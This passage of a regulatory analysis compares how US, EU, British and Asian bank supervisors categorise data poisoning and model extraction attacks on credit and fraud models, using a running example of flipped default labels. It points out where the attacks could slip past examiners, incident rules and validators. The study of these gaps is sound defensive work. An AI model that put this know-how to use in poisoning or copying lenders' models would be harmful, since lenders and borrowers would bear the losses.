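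On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI can create or change risks in existing categories such as operational, compliance and credit risk. Banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept.

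This approach suits attacks on credit models quite well, because one attack can affect several kinds of risk. OCC examiners assess seven: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic. Neither cyber risk nor model risk is on the list. In the broker's case, the accomplice's power to change loan outcomes is an operational weakness, and the unexpected defaults are credit losses. If the false labels had made the lender refuse applicants from one ethnic group, the lender would also have a compliance problem. A rival that used a stolen copy of the model to win customers would add to strategic risk.

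An attack is easier to miss when supervisors spread it across several risk categories. The OCC's examiners consider the results of their technology assessments when they judge other categories of risk, and the OCC's examples include operational, compliance and strategic risk but not credit risk. One examiner could note that too many employees can edit loan outcomes, and another that defaults in one segment are higher than predicted, without either connecting the two.

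The framework has 16 components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the two that matter most for theft and poisoning. One is data governance, which covers data quality, lineage (where data came from and how it has changed) and access. It also covers data that a system creates, including feedback, so it could apply when undetected fraud enters a fraud model's next training set as genuine payments.

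The cybersecurity component covers identity and access controls, data and model integrity, secure development, monitoring, incident response and recovery. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the model, so this component directly addresses poisoning. Access controls would help stop someone from downloading a model file. The component fits extraction through ordinary quotes less well, because the attacker alters nothing and uses access that the lender offers to everyone. Monitoring could catch this kind of extraction only if the bank watched for suspicious query patterns.

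The OCC's way of ranking AI uses could also help examiners, who can consider the consequences of a failure, how much a system does by itself and how closely people oversee it, instead of its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a simple logistic regression that approves loans automatically deserves close attention.

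The OCC notes that its model risk guidance already applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is therefore "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems. A bank could still use the framework for a credit model, and the OCC names credit decisions and fraud detection among the uses on the first page. But the framework creates no expectations for banks, so a bank that leaves its credit model out of its AI security work doesn't violate it.

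### Whether older rules close the gap

An ordinary credit model therefore falls under guidance that doesn't mention attacks, while the OCC wrote its material on data and model integrity mainly for other systems. The OCC's cybersecurity report also describes several older rules and guidance documents that apply whatever technology a bank uses.

The information security guidelines require banks to protect the security, confidentiality and integrity of customer information. A borrower's repayment record is customer information, so banks must guard against an unauthorised person changing it from "defaulted" to "repaid". The guidelines apply less clearly if someone alters a separate training file from which the bank has removed customers' names.

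A model's weights aren't customer information, so stealing them falls outside these guidelines unless the theft also exposes someone's data. Oksuz and colleagues showed that this can happen by using a copied model to infer whether a particular person was in the training data. Separate safety and soundness standards call for adequate procedures to safeguard a bank's assets, and a supervisor could reasonably count a valuable model as an asset. Neither the guidelines nor the standards are well suited to an attacker who copies a model by asking for quotes.

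The incident-notification rule requires a bank to tell its main federal supervisor about a sufficiently serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. A bank that mistakes 30 false labels for clerical errors may never make that determination. Suppliers must notify their bank customers when an incident has disrupted or degraded a service for at least four hours, or is likely to. A vendor's model keeps working while someone copies it, and a model with a backdoor appears to work normally, so these attacks may not trigger a notice.

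A bank that discovers an accomplice in one of these attacks may have to file a suspicious activity report, which banks use to tell the government about suspected crimes. The report gives the authorities a record of the attack, but it doesn't help the bank detect attacks.

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023, states that a bank remains responsible for work it gives to others, so it can't excuse a poisoned vendor model by blaming the vendor. The agencies that issued it can also examine some suppliers directly, which could be valuable if many banks use the same model. These examinations typically focus on services such as core banking systems, payments and mortgage processing, so a company that sells only credit scores may not be a priority.

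The supplier guidance is also about to change. In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union supervisor asked for comments on a replacement (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the deadline.

| Document | Does it cover an ordinary credit model? | Help against poisoning | Help against copying | Must banks follow it? |
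|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk guidance, April 2026 | Yes | Indirect, through checks on data and results | None | No |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Possibly, but it is meant more for generative and agentic AI | Data quality; integrity of data and models | Access controls and monitoring | No |
| Information security guidelines | Only the customer data it uses | Protection of customer records | Only if customer data could leak | Yes |
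| Incident-notification rule | Only in a serious incident | Little, unless the bank recognises the attack | Very little | Yes |
| Third-party guidance, 2023 | Yes, if a supplier provides it | Oversight of data and model suppliers | Oversight of suppliers that hold the model | No |

Together, these documents give a bank good reasons to protect its loan records and some reason to protect its model files, but very little help against someone who copies a model by collecting its answers.

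### Voluntary frameworks and unfinished work

More specific advice exists, but banks don't have to follow it. In February 2026 the US Treasury issued a glossary of AI terms and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, 2026). The framework has 230 control objectives. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicts in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that examiners will come to use the framework as a checklist, asking where a bank has put each control into practice and who is responsible for it. The firm says this has happened with other voluntary standards.

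The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to addressing attacks on credit models. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* describes a draft NIST document on AI and cybersecurity that covers protecting models, their training data and the computers they run on. Its example is a bank checking a third party's model for backdoors that could manipulate credit scoring or fraud detection. NIST's advice could reach banks through examiners, because the OCC already aligns its cybersecurity examinations with NIST's main cybersecurity framework.

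In April the federal agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, but they had apparently not done so by early December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has separately called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

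PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by June federal supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, without waiting for the results. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This material could matter for smaller banks, which the April guidance mostly leaves out.

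### The argument over flexible guidance

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to cut unnecessary burdens and focus examinations on the largest risks. Banks generally like this approach. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups support the 2023 supplier guidance because it sets out principles and lets each bank match its controls to its risks.

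Supervisors have good reasons to be flexible. A lender that gives instant online quotes is at greater risk from extraction than one whose loan officers see every application. A fixed list of defences could also do harm, because some popular ones work badly on credit data. For example, a rule that made every bank delete outliers from its training data could have removed the genuine defaults in the broker's segment and kept the false repayments.

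*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, offers a different defence. It argues that nobody can fully validate a model whose behaviour keeps changing after deployment, and that the agencies were honest to acknowledge this. That is a reasonable case for going slowly on generative AI, but a poor reason to leave attacks out of guidance on credit models, which FinRegLab describes as static between updates.

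Critics reply that flexible guidance leaves too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must work out many AI problems for themselves, especially with agentic systems. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap recent limits on when examiners can criticise a bank, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

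Those limits matter because the April guidance relies on examiners' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. In August the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that defines such practices and raises the standard for formal criticism, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). The OCC describes its main form of criticism, a "matter requiring attention", as a way to raise concerns about material financial risks. The broker's attack left the invented lender $1.35 million short. That is less than 0.005% of the assets of a $30 billion bank, so an examiner might struggle to justify formal criticism even after the loss, let alone before it.

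Harker (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. That is probably right for poisoning, since examiners need no new rule to ask who can change loan outcomes. The argument is less convincing for extraction, because none of the existing documents clearly calls for examiners to check for it.

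The agencies could fix much of this without prescribing particular defences. They could add deliberate tampering to the data problems that validators should consider, and ask banks to decide which of their models need to stay secret. Neither change would require a bank to buy anything, and a small bank with a simple scorecard could reasonably conclude that its model doesn't need to stay secret.

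## How do European, British and Asian supervisors place these attacks?

Authorities outside the United States don't agree on a category either. EU rules mostly treat model theft and data poisoning as security problems. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning, but that provision doesn't yet apply to credit scoring. The main British guidance covers models in detail but doesn't mention attacks. Singapore has written guidelines for AI as a whole that include cybersecurity.

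### The European Banking Authority's 2020 report

In January 2020 the EBA (2020) published a report on big data and advanced analytics, a term that includes machine learning. The report describes four pillars a bank needs to use these methods: data management, technological infrastructure, organisation and governance, and analytics methodology. It also lists "elements of trust", one of which is security.

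The EBA's report lists model stealing, poisoning attacks and adversarial attacks under security, which correspond to extraction, poisoning and evasion. The EBA suggested that model security could form part of a bank's information security management, the policies and controls that already protect its data and computers. US agencies issued guidance on credit models more than six years later, and it mentions neither model stealing nor poisoning.

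This has the same strengths and weaknesses as treating the attacks as cyber risk. Poisoning also concerns data quality, which the report treats as a separate element of trust. A bank that gave the whole problem to its security team would still need its modellers to notice that 30 defaults had been changed to repayments. The report isn't binding, so a bank can divide the work differently.

### A framework built on capital models

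Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez, of Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, tried to measure how risky a machine-learning model looks to a supervisor. Their paper gives their own views, not the central bank's. They started from how banks and supervisors validate internal ratings-based (IRB) models, which banks use to calculate capital, and identified 13 risk factors in three categories.

They then estimated how much each category matters for three uses of a model: calculating capital, scoring applicants, and setting provisions (the money a bank puts aside for expected losses). Supervisors don't publish such weights, so the researchers counted words in regulatory documents. For each use, they averaged the share of words belonging to each category across documents about that use, then added the average share across documents that apply to all three uses.

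| Category | Risk factors | Weight for capital | Weight for credit scoring | Weight for provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Stability, over-fitting, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), dynamic calibration, feature engineering | 7.90% | 6.41% | 6.38% |
| Technology | Transparency, carbon footprint, third-party providers, cyber-risk | 2.50% | 3.09% | 2.36% |
| Market conduct | Privacy, auditability, interpretability, biases | 3.75% | 5.13% | 3.90% |

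Cyber-risk is in the technology category, which has the lowest weight for every use. The weight is somewhat higher for credit scoring than for capital, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.19). A second test gives some evidence that technology worries regulators more in credit scoring. On average, 1.06 of the ten words around a technology term were negative in the credit-scoring documents, compared with 0.59 in the capital documents.

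These weights are a poor measure of how much regulators write about extraction or poisoning. The technology search terms include "model stealing" and "poisoning attacks", but also "cloud", "software" and "development", which are presumably much more common. The technology list also has only 30 terms, while the other lists have 54 and 51. "Data quality" counts towards statistics, so a regulator who wrote at length about checking training data would raise the statistics weight but not the technology weight.

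The final step gives each type of model a score from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) in each category, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results. XGBoost scored 2 in all three categories, so its total for credit scoring was 2 × 6.41 + 2 × 3.09 + 2 × 5.13 = 29.26. A penalised logistic regression scored 1 in all three, for a total of 14.63.

The technology scores depend on how transparent a model is and how many seconds it takes to train, and don't measure the risk of attack. The scores include training time because a model that takes longer to train is more likely to need cloud computing, which could expose it to attack. In the appendix, Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez define cyber-risk as the risk of moving to the cloud and suggest measuring it by a model's share of the bank's total computing needs.

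These scores would be misleading as a ranking of attack risk. Logistic regression got the lowest technology score, although it is among the easiest types of model to copy. The random forest scored 3, although forests seem to withstand random label flipping better.

Correcting the scores wouldn't be enough, because the weight on technology is so low. Suppose a supervisor raised the logistic regression's technology score from 1 to 5 because the model is easy to steal. Its total for credit scoring would rise to 26.99, still below the 27.45 of a single decision tree and the 29.26 of XGBoost. It would remain the least risky of the five models tested.

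Under the proposed measure of auditability, a complicated model counts as easier to audit if someone can copy it accurately in a simpler form. This is reasonable, since an auditor can study the copy. But knowing that a simple copy works would also help a thief, although the thief would have to make one with less information than the bank has.

Supervisors have good reason to give cyber-risk more weight than word counts suggest. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez cite research by Aldasoro and colleagues, who found that cyber losses are a small part of total operational losses but a significant part of what firms could lose in a very bad year. The second figure matters more for judging whether a bank will survive.

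### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) risk, which it defines to include threats to the security of networks and information systems, and of any tool or process that depends on technology. A credit model is such a tool whether or not it counts as AI. DORA doesn't mention extraction or poisoning, but several of its requirements apply to them.

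A bank must identify the information it needs to protect, limit access to it, preserve its integrity and confidentiality, and look for unusual activity. Training data and model files should both count as such information, so supervisors have a firm legal basis for asking who can change a loan's recorded outcome and whether anyone reviews the changes. The bank must also keep backups, which it would need to rebuild a model after an attack.

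Incident reporting is less likely to reveal an attack on a model. A bank must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an ICT incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send further reports, with the final one normally due within a month. To count as major, an incident generally has to affect a critical service and meet a further test, such as passing two thresholds for harm. One such threshold is a cost of more than €100,000.

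A poisoning attack that left a lender €1.35 million short would easily exceed the cost threshold. The rules also count lost revenue as a cost, unlike the operational loss data used for capital. But the bank has to recognise the incident first, as it does under the US notification rule.

DORA requires yearly tests of the systems behind a bank's critical or important functions. The most significant firms must also have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least once every three years. These testers could try to download a credit model or alter some training labels, which would show more about the bank's defences than a review of its policies. However, DORA doesn't require the tests to cover these targets, and banks may consider payment systems more urgent.

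The rules on suppliers help against poisoned vendor models and data. Banks must assess technology suppliers, keep a register of their contracts and secure rights such as audit access. European authorities also directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A small firm that sells credit scores is unlikely to be on that list, so the bank must still check it.

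Copying a model by requesting loan quotes fits DORA poorly. DORA's requirement to look for unusual activity could lead a bank to notice someone submitting hundreds of similar applications. But if every request came through the normal form and received a normal answer, it is doubtful that the attacker compromised any system, and the bank may have no incident to report.

### The AI Act

The AI Act contains the EU's most specific rule on attacks against models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or of ready-made components used in training, inputs designed to make a model fail, and "confidentiality attacks".

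The article doesn't mention model extraction or stealing by name, but it probably covers extraction, because stealing a secret model is naturally described as an attack on its confidentiality. It is less certain that the article covers collecting answers that a lender gives to anyone who asks. The Act's introductory text also mentions membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

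The list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. The introductory text says that systems used to calculate banks' capital requirements shouldn't count as high-risk either. The credit-scoring entry covers only individuals, so it doesn't apply to loans to companies.

The exclusion of fraud models matters because outsiders can poison them more easily than credit models. It spares banks some paperwork on systems that protect customers. DORA still covers these systems, but no EU rule specifically requires banks to protect fraud models from poisoned data.

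The system's provider must meet Article 15. A bank that builds its own scoring model is the provider, while a bank that buys one must mainly use it as instructed and monitor it. Providers that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank could still argue that a particular defence wasn't "appropriate", and lenders that use only logistic regression may dispute that they have an AI system.

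The EU's 2026 amendments postponed Article 15's requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, no bank has to comply with them. A system in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could argue that yearly retraining on new data doesn't change the design. If that argument were accepted, an old model would stay outside the rule even though each retraining gives attackers a new opportunity to poison it.

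The delay leaves DORA as the main binding protection. DORA and the AI Act are meant to work together, and the EBA found no significant contradictions when it compared the AI Act with EU banking law in November 2025.

### The European Central Bank's guide to internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB) approaches capital models through validation. Its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, explains how it interprets the rules when a bank asks to use its own risk estimates. In the new material on machine learning, the ECB asks banks to make sure their models are explainable and that better performance justifies any added complexity.

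Explainability could help expose an attack, although neither requirement is about attacks. If the bank can show which inputs lowered a segment's probability of default (PD), a reviewer is more likely to ask why loans to people in new jobs suddenly look safe. A convincing explanation could also mislead the reviewer, because the false records support it. Extraction is less of a concern here, since borrowers don't normally see the estimates.

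The guide isn't law, but banks have good reason to follow it, because the ECB can refuse permission to use a model or impose conditions on it.

### Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats models as a risk in their own right. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024, sets out five principles covering the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

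The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 defines model risk as the potential for harm from errors in a model or from inappropriate use of its output. Poisoning fits this definition but extraction doesn't, for much the same reasons as under the US guidance. The statement doesn't name either attack.

The PRA expects British banks to classify their models by importance and complexity and pay more attention to the higher classes. Complexity can depend on factors such as the quality of the input data and how hard the model is to explain. Like the US agencies, the PRA doesn't list how easily outsiders can query the model as a factor, so the invented lender's formula would rank as simple.

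SS1/23 is aimed at banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Most small lenders don't have that permission, including some that offer instant online decisions. As with the US guidance, the principles may not apply to the lenders whose models are easiest to query.

Separate, binding rules on operational resilience require British banks to identify their important services and keep any disruption within limits they set themselves. These rules are useful when an attack stops a service, but data poisoning and model stealing normally don't.

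The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published a paper on AI in April 2025. It considers four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and changes in the threat from cyberattacks. Poisoned credit data could belong to the first area because it affects lending decisions, and to the fourth because it results from an attack. Poisoned data from a credit bureau could also affect several lenders at once, which is the kind of risk to the whole financial system that the committee monitors.

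British authorities have mostly applied existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI. In such a test, supervisors could ask several lenders what would happen if the same supplier had sent them false repayment records. Supervisors would probably learn more from this than from amending SS1/23 to mention poisoning.

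### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), first treated the subject as model risk. Its information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) reported on a review of banks' practices, with sections on data management, validation, monitoring and third-party AI. MAS has since adopted the broader category of AI risk management. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

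The November 2025 draft shows how MAS intended to fit attacks into this category. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft defined an AI model as a method that turns assumptions and input data into outputs such as estimates or decisions, and excluded tools that rely only on predefined rules. The invented lender's regression would probably count as AI because its weights came from training.

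MAS proposed that institutions judge the importance of each AI use by at least its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Including reliance is helpful because a simple model that approves loans automatically could then rank as important, as it could under the OCC's framework. As in the United States and Britain, institutions wouldn't have to include how easily outsiders can query a model in this assessment, though they could.

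The draft listed 12 kinds of control to apply over an AI system's life. Controls on data management, third-party AI, testing, monitoring and change management could help against poisoning, and a separate item covered technology and cybersecurity risks. Baker McKenzie also describes an independent review and a technology and cybersecurity review before an important system goes live.

Having both reviews is a good way to deal with an attack that crosses categories, but each reviewer could separately approve a poisoned model. The bank might catch the broker's accomplice only if the reviewers compared their findings.

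Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that the draft said data poisoning could compromise a generative AI model's responses. A bank could wrongly conclude from this wording, as from the OCC's similar wording, that its older credit models are safe. The risk of this mistake is smaller in Singapore because the cybersecurity controls apply to all types of AI.

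Singapore's requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability apply a year later, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new rules. In the draft, the life cycle controls included nearly everything that would directly hinder theft or poisoning. A Singapore bank can therefore wait until October 2028 to meet the expectations most relevant to these attacks, although it will already have general duties to manage its technology risks.

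Like the US supplier guidance, the final MAS guidelines keep responsibility with the bank. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines make institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide as part of a service.

MAS guidelines aren't law, but the authority can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks. A handbook published in March 2026 offers banks practical help. Digital Policy Alert says MAS developed it with a consortium of 24 members, including banks and insurers. In July MAS and Singapore's banking association formed a taskforce on AI-driven cyber and technology risk. Tan says its purpose is to strengthen the industry against risks from the most advanced AI models, which seems to refer more to attacks that use AI than to attacks on banks' credit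 models.

Singapore's clearest reference to both attacks comes from its Cyber Security Agency, which is not a financial supervisor. *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) groups data poisoning, extraction and evasion under "adversarial machine learning" and refers readers to MITRE ATLAS for examples. The advice is voluntary. Because it covers every industry, it doesn't explain how a lender can answer applicants without revealing too much about its model.

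The Hong Kong Monetary Authority published 12 high-level principles on banks' use of AI in November 2019. It holds the board and senior managers accountable and expects banks to use good data, validate their AI rigorously, oversee vendors and maintain effective cybersecurity. Like MAS, it covers model quality and security in one document, which gives banks a reason to consider them together. In August 2024 it added consumer-protection principles for generative AI, including fairness and disclosure to customers.

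### Comparing the categories

In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, also put cyber risk in one group and model risk, data quality and governance in another, although a poisoned credit model belongs in both.

The best argument for the EU's approach is that DORA gives supervisors enforceable rules on access and data integrity. Singapore's approach seems better at getting model validators and security staff to examine the same model, but its guidelines aren't binding and don't yet apply.

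None of these arrangements deals well with model stealing through ordinary quote requests, so banks have to decide for themselves how much to reveal in an online quote.

| Authority | Document | Category used | Are extraction and poisoning named? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | Report on big data and advanced analytics, 2020 | Security | Both | No |
| European Union | DORA | ICT risk | Neither | Yes |
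| European Union | AI Act, Article 15 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Poisoning; extraction probably falls under "confidentiality attacks" | Yes, from December 2027 for credit scoring |
| ECB | Guide to internal models, 2025 | Model risk in capital calculations | Neither | No, but the ECB decides whether a bank may use its model |
| PRA | SS1/23 | Model risk | Neither | No |
| MAS | AI risk management guidelines, 2026 | AI risk, including cybersecurity | The 2025 draft named poisoning, for generative AI | No |
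| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* | Adversarial machine learning | Both | No |
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Model risk guidance, April 2026 | Model risk | Neither | No |
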